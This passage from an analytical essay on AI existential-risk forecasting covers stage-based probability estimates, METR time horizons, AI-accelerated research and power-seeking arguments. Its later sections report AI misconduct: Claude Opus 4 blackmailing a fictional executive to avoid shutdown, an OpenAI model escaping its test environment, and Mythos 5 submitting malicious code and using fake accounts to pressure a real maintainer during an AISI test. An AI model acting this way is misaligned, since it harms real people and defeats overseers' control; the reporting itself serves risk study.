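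Forum writer TFD points out in *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* that slightly overestimating each of many routes to an outcome can make almost anything look likely. If there are ten routes, no two of which can happen together, and each has a true chance of 1%, the total is 10%. Someone who guesses a modest-sounding 3% for each will get 30%. TFD adds that people rarely do this sum, and instead just call the case for something "disjunctive" and leave the listener to imagine a large total.

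### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage, and so a 2% chance of winning the nomination. By the following March Trump had passed four of them. At 50% each, he had a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put it at 74%.

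Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, took this as a clear case of an error that he named in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. He thinks people who break an event into stages tend to go wrong in three ways:

- They don't adjust enough for the earlier stages. Even someone who tries to imagine Trump winning four stages will learn less from it than someone who watches it happen.
- They forget that there may be several ways to reach a stage, or ways around it.
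- They shy away from very high probabilities, so every extra stage pulls the product down. A sceptic with a motive can get as low as they like by listing more stages.

A later Alignment Forum entry, *multiple stage fallacy*, narrows the criticism of Silver. His low forecast may have been reasonable in advance, since Trump surprised a lot of people. Silver's error was assuming that even after passing four stages, Trump would have at most a 50% chance of passing each remaining one.

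Soares made the same criticism of Carlsmith. People who try to look reasonably uncertain about each of $n$ steps will end up with an overall probability near 1 in $2^n$, which is 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worried that it came mostly from the number of steps. His own estimate was 77% when he used three steps and 69% when he used six, and he concluded that he hadn't fully avoided the problem either.

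Carlsmith anticipated the objection and included a version with only three premises, to which he assigned 65%, 35% and 20%. These multiply to 4.6%, so the number of steps made almost no difference to his estimate. This is a weak test, however, because by then he was used to thinking in terms of six premises, as he admits, and knew what answer they gave. The short version should give at least as high a figure as the long one, because it requires less to be true, but its figure was slightly lower.

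His better reply is that some claims really are conjunctive. If someone predicts that next New Year's Day lightning will strike you while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery, it is right to multiply the probabilities of the parts. It takes skill to split a claim into its actual parts. If one underlying fact drives several steps, that fact should be a premise itself. In Trump's case, that premise might have been that he was a very effective campaigner.

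Yudkowsky had called Jeff Kaufman's estimate for cryonics, the practice of freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them, an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. Kaufman (2016) replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that he had made every probability conditional on the earlier ones, and had said so in a footnote. He also defended the method, saying that businesses routinely use it to estimate how many people will get through each step of a process such as buying something, and that the results are much better than guessing the overall rate. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post quotes a discussion on Kaufman's Facebook page in which a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that the top forecasters there used the method all the time.

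Kaufman also offered the best evidence for Yudkowsky's side. The first version of his model had so many categories of "other" problems that together they gave cryonics a 75% chance of failing for unspecified reasons. He noticed the problem and fixed it, which shows that the bias is real but that someone who looks for it can correct it. Calling the method a fallacy doesn't show that a particular estimate is wrong.

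People also make the opposite mistake. In psychologists' puzzles, they often fail to multiply the probabilities of independent events in a chain, and van Gelder (2016), in *the multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem*, suggests that Yudkowsky's analysis may help explain why. Outside puzzles, the events in a chain are rarely independent. For example, a candidate who wins the early primaries usually has a better chance in the later ones. People's reluctance to multiply may therefore be a good habit that they mistakenly apply to the puzzles.

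A more recent dispute shows how hard it is to tell whether someone has adjusted enough. The philosophy blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, and gave five ways in which things could turn out fine:

- People never build superintelligent agents (10%).
- Ordinary training is enough to align them (70%).
- If it isn't, better alignment methods are (70%).
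- If those fail too, a near miss leads people to shut the systems down (60%).
- If nobody does, the AI still proves unable to defeat humanity (20%).

The chance that all five hopes fail is $0.9 \times 0.3 \times 0.3 \times 0.4 \times 0.8$, or 2.6%. The blogger knew about the multiple-stage fallacy but denied committing it, on the grounds that each probability was conditional on the previous hopes having failed.

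Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied that calling a probability conditional doesn't make it conditional. He objected in particular to the blogger's taking "the outside view on each step", that is, judging each claim by how uncertain such claims generally are. By the fourth step, the forecaster is supposed to be picturing a specific world in which two separate hopes for alignment have already failed, and how uncertain such claims are in general is a poor guide to that world. In Harms's deliberately silly example, someone gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each year of the coming century, provided it survived the year before. That person ends up with a 63% chance that everyone dies within the century, merely because 99% felt reasonable for any single year.

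Splitting raises the estimated risk in that example instead of lowering it. The direction depends on whether the person multiplies chances of disaster or chances of survival.

### Counting the ways to survive

Three philosophers, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from survival and ask what could save humanity from AI. They describe four layers of safety:

- Technical plateau: the science is too hard, and AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity.
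- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it powerful enough.
- Alignment: powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable any system that has such a goal.

They call this a Swiss cheese model, after a model of accidents that treats each safeguard as a slice with holes, where harm gets through only if the holes line up. Humanity survives if even one layer holds. Their time horizon is a few thousand years, much longer than Carlsmith's, and they also count humanity as "destroyed" if it nearly goes extinct or loses the ability to make meaningful choices.

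They then work out the risk for several imaginary people. Each layer's percentage is the chance that the layer holds if the layers before it have failed.

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
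| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's risk is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, although their estimates for any one layer differ by a factor of only nine. (The preprint also gives 24% for someone who thinks each layer has a 25% chance of holding. The correct figure is 32%.)

Cappelen and colleagues think that each layer faces serious problems, so strong optimism is unwarranted, and that the risk is at least 5%. To keep the risk down to 5%, even someone who is 80% sure of a plateau of either kind would need to be 75% sure that alignment or oversight would work if there were no plateau.

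They also point out that the layers protect us less if their failures are not independent, and some of the problems they describe affect more than one layer. Strategic conflict between AI systems and people, for instance, would make the systems harder to both align and oversee. The bad world from the earlier example shows how much this could matter. Suppose there is a 40% chance that each layer is 90% likely to fail, and that otherwise each is about 23% likely to fail. Each layer still has a 50% chance of failing overall, as it does for the moderate optimist, but the chance that all four fail is 26% instead of 6.25%.

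The formula can handle this, but only if whoever fills in the numbers estimates each one on the assumption that the earlier layers have failed. Yudkowsky accused Silver of not doing this.

The survival model and the conjunctive argument use the same arithmetic, because a layer failing in one is a step happening in the other. Subtracting each of Carlsmith's six probabilities from 100% turns his premises into layers that hold with probabilities of 35%, 20%, 60%, 35%, 60% and 5%, and the chance that all six fail is again 5.1%. The higher estimate doesn't depend on the framing either. Bentham's Bulldog lists ways to survive and arrives at 2.6%, while Soares lists steps to catastrophe and arrives at 77%. They disagree about the inputs, mainly about whether alignment is likely to work.

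When the argument is a list of steps towards losing control, a sceptic can ask for proof of each one. Cappelen and colleagues deliberately list layers of protection instead, and ask the optimist to explain which layer will hold and why. That is a fair demand, but a list of layers can be padded as easily as a list of steps. Adding a fifth layer with a 50% chance of holding would halve the moderate optimist's risk to 3.1%.

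Soares wanted a more radical account in which survival requires several things to go right. He suggested three requirements: at least 20 years to prepare, an alignment problem that turns out to be fairly easy, and a research culture that works on it seriously and competently. Illustrative probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which he stressed were not his own, multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith replied that people might well survive without all three, for example if a less competent research community solved an easy version of the problem. Existential-risk researchers make the same objection to the sceptics, who they say list steps as necessary without showing that they are.

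Cappelen and colleagues apply similar reasoning to time. They doubt that oversight can work for thousands of years, because small risks add up. Harms's silly example has the same structure, and it fails because a century of safe years would be good evidence that the next year will be safe too. Their argument therefore needs a reason why the danger keeps coming back. They argue that it does because developers who have made a system safe tend to use that success to build a more powerful one.

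### What a fault tree adds

Safety engineers can use a fault tree to show both a chain of steps and a list of routes. The engineer writes the accident at the top and works down to its causes. An AND gate means that everything directly below it must happen, and an OR gate means that any one thing directly below it is enough.

The tree also shows where supposedly separate safeguards depend on the same thing. For example, a cooling system might have two pumps, either of which can do the job, and each with a 1 in 100 chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both pumps is 1 in 10,000. But if the pumps share a power supply that fails 1 time in 1,000, the chance rises to about 11 in 10,000. Two AI monitors built from the same model might share a weakness in a similar way, since whatever gets past one could easily get past the other.

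A fault tree is useful for deciding which steps to guard, even when the probabilities are rough. If three routes to losing control each have five steps at 50%, with the first two steps shared by all three routes and the rest independent, the overall risk is 8.3%. Blocking a step that belongs to only one route lowers the risk to 5.9%, while blocking either shared step lowers it to zero because every route requires both.

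The method suits AI poorly for two reasons. Unlike a broken pump, a capable AI that found one route blocked might try a different one, so blocking a step could make other branches more likely. Engineers also know how often pumps fail from watching thousands of them, but nobody has similar records for permanent loss of control, so the numbers at the bottom of the tree would be judgments of the same kind as Carlsmith's.

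### Asking AI researchers directly

One can also ask people for the final probability directly, without estimating each step. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied, a response rate of about 15%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Katja Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports that the median respondent gave a 5% chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity.

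A different group of respondents gave a median estimate of 10% for the same outcome arising specifically from people's inability to control advanced AI. This narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one that includes it, so at least some of the answers must depend on the wording. Mentioning a cause seems to make the outcome easier to imagine, while splitting it into many uncertain steps tends to make it seem less likely.

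Because the response rate was low, the people who replied may be more or less worried than those who didn't. Expertise in building AI also doesn't make someone good at forecasting its effects on the world, and the answers predate the AI agents of 2025 and 2026. A single overall figure doesn't show which steps a respondent thinks will happen, so two researchers who both answer 5% might disagree about every premise on Carlsmith's list.

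## Becoming capable enough, including by improving itself

Most of the proposed sequences, including Carlsmith's, require AI to become highly capable. An incompetent AI can do damage if people rely on it too much, but it could not take power away from them.

### What counts as capable enough

The abilities that matter are those that would help a system get its way against opposition: long-term planning, strategy, hacking, persuasion, and research that produces new technology, including better AI. How strong these abilities would need to be depends on the opponent. For example, an AI that could outwit a hospital's IT department might fail against a national intelligence agency.

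An AI system could do great harm without being superintelligent, though people often set the bar there. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a commentary from an American think tank, quotes Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as greatly outperforming humans in virtually every domain of interest. A system like that would presumably be capable enough, but one that was far better than any human at hacking and mediocre at everything else could still shut down hospitals and ports. To hold on to power while the whole world tried to take it back, a system would need more than hacking skills, above all strategy, but it still wouldn't need to be better than humans at everything.

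AI systems can also make up for limited skill with speed and numbers. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that AI agents are typically several times faster than human experts on the tasks they complete. Developers can also run many copies at once, and ten thousand copies that hacked competently and without rest would be a serious threat even if none of them was brilliant.

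### Why sceptics doubt it

Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at Georgia Tech, has studied information technology for four decades and thinks the fear of an all-powerful AI is misguided. TUN's *Georgia Tech Scholar*, a news summary of his paper in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, describes three mistakes that he sees in it:

1. People assume that machines are on their way to a general superintelligence, although experts don't even agree on what general intelligence is. Being very fast at narrow tasks, such as crunching data, doesn't make a machine capable of broad and flexible problem-solving.
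2. People assume that AI will start to act without human direction as computing power grows. But a chatbot waits for a prompt, and a recommendation algorithm needs somebody to give it an objective. In one boat-racing game, an AI went round part of the course collecting points instead of racing. It was exploiting a loophole in the designers' scoring, and designers can fix that kind of mistake by reprogramming the machine.
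3. People assume that a clever program could take over the physical world. It would need robots, factories, energy and communications, and a way to maintain them all. Computing itself also takes energy and space.

The first argument matters less for particular abilities. An AI can be dangerously good at hacking whether or not people agree on what general intelligence is. The chatbot example in the second argument is out of date, since AI agents now do hours of work on a single instruction, though a person still gives it. The remark about reprogramming assumes that people will notice the fault in time and that the system will let them fix it. Existential-risk researchers doubt both assumptions. The third argument is mostly about physical power, which is a separate step, but the limits on energy and computing also apply to self-improvement.

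In July 2025, Brookings argued on more technical grounds that AI companies were not very close to building anything that could threaten humanity. It cited a March 2025 survey by a professional association of AI researchers, in which 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. The association's report listed weaknesses in long-term planning, continual learning, memory, causal reasoning, and dealing with the physical world. Brookings added that larger training runs were bringing diminishing returns, and that the newer gains were smaller and limited to fields like mathematics and coding, where the right answers are clear enough for training to reward them.

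Some of this is now out of date. Brookings wrote that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of a normal human technician, and concluded that there was plenty of time to work on alignment. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", its term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

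The survey is harder to judge because it asked only about scaling, while much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics has come from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. The point about clear answers has held up best. The research group Epoch AI found in *Have AI capabilities accelerated* that progress had sped up on three measures, but these measures were concentrated in programming and mathematics. It warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

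### Time horizons

The best-known evidence on long tasks is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. METR measures a task's length by how long it would take a skilled human.

To measure it, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives an AI agent six attempts at each task and fits a curve to the results:

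$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a - b \log t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the human time, $a$ reflects the agent's ability, and $b$ is how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the value of $t$ at which the curve crosses 50%.

An agent with a two-hour horizon has, on average, a 50% chance of succeeding at two-hour tasks, but its chance varies from task to task. GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

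The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3, a model from April 2025, at about 110 minutes, and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. By May 2026 the best models had become too capable for the tests, so METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable and added longer tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on the new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued for another year, the horizon would grow tenfold, to nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

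Forecasters have struggled to keep up with this progress. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By March a new model had reached roughly 12 hours, though that measurement was very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the forecast much too conservative. November's 27 hours is close to the original guess, but the two aren't directly comparable because METR changed the tasks.

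Two reanalyses suggest that the trend is more reliable than any single figure. METR had treated the human times as exact, although some came from only a few attempts and others were estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for this uncertainty and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons themselves changed much more, rising by 28 to 47% when failed human attempts were counted. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by the statistician William Fithian (2026), analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. So a steady doubling of the time horizon doesn't mean that AI is gaining ability at a steady rate.

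### What the tests leave out

METR's standard tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions, and have answers that a computer can check. This allows fair comparisons, but most jobs aren't like that. A two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project could do in two hours, without working with colleagues. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic checks.

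The November update therefore included tasks that depend on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated the designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

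OpenAI has published figures on real work. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), it estimated how often its agents completed research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these results:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

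The rates also varied a lot by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

Performance has improved impressively since March, but it is far below what one might expect from METR's tests. A straight line through the two October figures gives a 50% horizon of about two hours, compared with up to 27 hours on METR's tasks.

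The writer Ramez Naam makes the same comparison at 80% reliability in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) and finds a larger gap. He estimates that, on METR's scale, the best models of September 2026 should have managed tasks of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure, which works out at about 12 minutes.

Part of this gap may arise because some real research tasks are impossible for anyone. If one in five is, no agent can do better than 80%. The figures would be easier to interpret if OpenAI also published how often its human researchers finish such tasks in the estimated time. Even so, Naam has good reason to prefer data from real work to extrapolations from tests.

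The tests cover hacking and some kinds of research, but they hardly measure persuasion or strategy against an opponent who responds, which also matter for control. An AI could have a time horizon of several weeks on software tasks and still be easy to outmanoeuvre.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Winfield imagined an AI that improves itself into a superintelligence. The process today is less direct, with companies using their current models to help build the next ones. OpenAI stresses that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

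In the second half of 2026, METR studied how much this helps at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks there, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

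Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks were rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it.

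The public can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it might help competitors. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

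Still, the result surprised people who follow the subject closely. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI helps to build a better one.)

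### Why a doubling might lead to much more

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI must already be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra did not work on the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence.

Better models come from more computing power for training and from better training methods. Suppose each normally provides half of the progress. If only the methods speed up, they must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, because $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 3 = 2$. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

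Finding better methods takes both researchers' work, $L$, and computing power for experiments, $C$. In a simple model where the two matter equally,

$$\text{rate of discovery} \propto \sqrt{L \times C}$$

If $C$ follows its old trend, discovering things two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much work.

Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more work. Cotra roughly estimates that AI currently multiplies researchers' work about tenfold, as if each had ten days to work for every day that passes. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about twelvefold, though people may not be good at judging their own productivity.

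The worry is that AI progress will compound, because better AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI sooner. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This is the modern version of the "intelligence explosion" that I. J. Good described in 1965.

Whether self-improvement speeds up or levels off depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. Suppose each round of improvement is $r$ times as large as the one before. If $r$ is 0.7, the rounds shrink, and all of them add up to about 3.3 times the first. If $r$ is 1.2, the rounds grow, and ten of them add up to about 26 times the first. Nobody has measured $r$ for AI research, and it could change as the research goes on.

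### What might slow it down

Jerry Kaplan, who teaches a Stanford course on the social and economic effects of AI, thinks runaway improvement is a fallacy because nearly every process reaches a limit. In Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, he imagines improving a web browser until it loads a page in one second instead of ten, and then in a tenth of a second, but points out that no further work will make it load the page before the user asks for it.

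That is true, but the browser became a hundred times faster along the way. The argument shows that self-improvement must end somewhere, but Kaplan gives no reason to think it will end before AI is capable enough to be dangerous.

Computing power is a more specific obstacle. Researchers need it to test their ideas, and a thousand ideas are worth little if a company can test only ten. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would have a strong incentive to buy more computing power for their experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, which is a different thing. Tadepalli uses a model from Greenblatt:

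$$\text{software progress} \propto L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}$$

In this model, tripling progress with extra work alone would take about seven times as much work. If computing power for experiments tripled too, tripling the work would be enough. After allowing for such growth, Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration, compared with METR's estimate of 80%.

This matters for control as well as forecasting. More copies of an AI can do more work, but more experiments require chips, electricity and data centres, which people own and governments can regulate. Tadepalli concludes that his result favours rules restricting computing power for research.

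AI labour also costs money. Efosa Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that top researchers at OpenAI spend $23,000 a day on coding agents.

The parts of research that AI does badly can hold back the rest. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, examined how work other than coding limits the gain from faster coding. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole job gets only 1.8 times faster:

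$$\frac{1}{0.5 + 0.5/10} \approx 1.8$$

Even instant coding would only double the speed of research, because coding takes up half the time. The other half includes choosing what to work on and judging what a result means, which are similar to the tasks that models did badly on in METR's tests. This obstacle would shrink if models became good at judgment too.

Ben Lorica reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding deserves some weight because METR saw far more of the evidence than any of its critics. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell how thoroughly METR ruled them out.

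Even if the sceptics are right about runaway improvement, AI could become capable enough. Neither Carlsmith's argument nor RAND's list requires an AI to improve itself, and human researchers could make AI that capable, though more slowly. A slower pace would mainly give people more time to notice what was happening and respond.

### How far AI has come

AI has gone furthest in hacking. Kaplan says that Anthropic's Mythos model reportedly found more than 10,000 severe software flaws within hours in 2026, though he suspects that many were the same bug in different forms. That year, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and got into Hugging Face's systems by using flaws in both companies' software. OpenAI had switched off the model's safeguards and asked it for advanced attacks, so the episode is better evidence of ability than of bad intentions.

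Automated research is less advanced, but its progress has already prompted warnings. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic said in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for doubled progress. Cotra concluded from METR's findings that the company had probably crossed it already.

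There is the least evidence for strategy, the one ability Baum struggled to imagine a takeover without. Long software projects require planning, but not against opponents who are trying to make the plan fail.

AI has probably not taken this step in full, but the confident claims made in 2025 that it was nowhere near doing so no longer hold up. Researchers still disagree about whether success on tasks with checkable results will carry over to work that needs judgment, and whether faster research will keep making further research faster. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If it succeeds and progress still doesn't speed up much, the people who argued that bottlenecks would limit progress will have been right.

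## Acting against the people in charge

An AI could be very good at hacking and strategy and still do nothing its operators would object to. Most of the proposed sequences therefore also require it to act against the people in charge. That means doing something they have forbidden, or clearly would have forbidden, because it helps the AI achieve its goals.

### From mistakes to hostile aims

People call an AI "rogue" for at least four different things:

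- A mistake: the system tries to do what its operators want and gets it wrong. For example, it deletes the wrong folder because two folders have similar names.
- Working around a rule to finish a task: the system needs a file that it has no permission to open, so it finds somebody's password and uses that.
- A lasting goal that conflicts with people's goals: the system pursues something nobody asked for, from one task to the next. It might keep protecting another AI from deletion, whatever job it is doing at the time.
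- An aim to disempower people: the system sets out to take away their control, either for its own sake or as part of a plan.

The same act can fit several of these descriptions, so it helps to know what would make the system stop. A system that made a mistake would stop once it was corrected. A system that was working around a rule would have no reason to continue once it had finished the task or found a permitted way to do it. A system with a lasting goal would try again later by other means.

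The sequences differ in how much they require:

| Sequence | The least that would satisfy it |
|---|---|
| Barrett and colleagues | None of the four, since operators can lose control through their own errors |
| Sienicki and Sienicki | None of the four if a person misuses the system |
| Winfield | A mistake, since the AI may consume resources by accident |
| Carlsmith | Seeking power as a means to some other goal |
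| Baum | A goal that would lead the system to take over, even a harmless-sounding one |
| Vermeer (RAND) | An aim to cause human extinction |

RAND's scenario requires the most, since an AI that took over the world but left people alive would not meet it. Carlsmith's systems need not be hostile, and they may not even need a lasting goal. An agent with a year-long assignment has a goal for a year, and it could take resources without permission to get around an obstacle. As tasks get longer, it becomes harder to tell whether an agent is working around a rule or pursuing a lasting goal.

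### Why an AI might seek power

The argument that power is useful for most goals, which Carlsmith relies on, comes down to roughly five premises:

1. The system makes and carries out plans to achieve objectives, using a model of the world.
2. Power, such as money, computing resources, access or freedom from interference, would help with most objectives it might have.
3. Its model of the world is accurate enough to show this.
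4. Nothing in its objectives gives it enough reason to leave that power alone.
5. It has an opportunity to gain power that is worth the risk of failing.

If all five premises are true, the system will seek power. The second is strongest for long, open-ended tasks, because a system asked to translate one page would gain little from owning a data centre. Developers try to make the fourth false through training. The fifth depends on the system's capability, since a weak system that tried to seize power would almost certainly fail.

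Carlsmith contrasts the result with an ordinary industrial accident. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but a capable power-seeking system would also try to spread and look for ways to outwit the people trying to remove it.

Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in a 2019 article that drives to survive or dominate come from natural selection, which shaped animals but not AI.

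The usual reply is that none of the five premises involves a drive. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that has to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that even if it places no value on its own existence. LeCun answered that this reason would disappear once the robot had delivered the coffee, and that designers would have to be very foolish to leave out safeguards. So the disagreement is over how easily designers can make the fourth premise false.

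In tests in 2025, Anthropic placed its Claude Opus 4 model in a simulated company and let it discover that its operators planned to shut it down. In one run, the model threatened to reveal a fictional executive's affair. The Jerusalem Post reports blackmail or similar misconduct in up to 96% of the scenarios tested, most often when the model faced replacement or its goals conflicted.

Anthropic later traced this behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. If that is right, a model can imitate stories and so act as if it had a drive to survive, without natural selection or sound reasoning about its goals. That counts against LeCun's claim that the drive won't appear unless somebody builds it in. But Anthropic also says it has fully removed the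 behaviour from newer models, which supports his view that designers can fix such problems.

### What had happened by 2023

Carlsmith's argument was mostly theoretical when he made it, and it still was in 2023. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) found no public case of a misaligned AI seeking power. Hadshar interviewed only six researchers, all of whom worked on existential risk, and some of them thought that the systems of the time weren't goal-directed enough to seek power.

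The review found strong evidence of specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the literal wording of an objective without achieving what people intended. In one case, a hospital screening system used predicted spending as a measure of illness. Because less money had been spent on Black patients, it rated them as less sick than equally ill white patients. The system wasn't rebelling or trying to get around anything. Hadshar concluded that the evidence was too weak to be very confident either that power-seeking AI was a large existential risk or that it posed none.

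AI agents now work for hours with real tools, and their misconduct is no longer confined to toy problems and simulations.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well several of them could hack. Each model had to retrieve a protected piece of data, called a flag, from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on and turned off the safeguards that normally limit hacking.

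Its security team then noticed data leaving one of its systems through the Tor anonymity network. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that the institute reviewed 122 runs and found 10 in which an agent had acted against real people or organisations without permission. There were 19 such actions, of which Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

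In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project run by someone uninvolved in the test. It then created several fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer refused, and the institute knows of no real-world harm. Out-Law reports that the institute had never before seen unprompted deception this severe aimed at a real person.

The model's conduct was far more serious than a mistake, but everything it did was aimed at getting the flag. It was also a small example of power-seeking, since the fake accounts were meant to influence someone whose approval the model needed. Hadshar's finding that no public examples of power-seeking existed is therefore out of date, although this one falls far short of the lasting, large-scale power-seeking in Carlsmith's argument.

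### The replays

Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as "personas", meaning fictional characters in the exercise. If it believed that, the episode might have been a misunderstanding. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested this explanation at the institute by replaying the incident without an internet connection.

During long tasks, an agent periodically replaces its full record with a summary and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and inserted up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the internet was real. Then they either let the model continue or asked it directly about the situation.

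After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and outside the scope of the test. But when left to continue the task, it went on attacking in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 samples.

Five of the six other models in the main comparison, all except Claude Opus 5.5, also frequently continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. But the result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and actions in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

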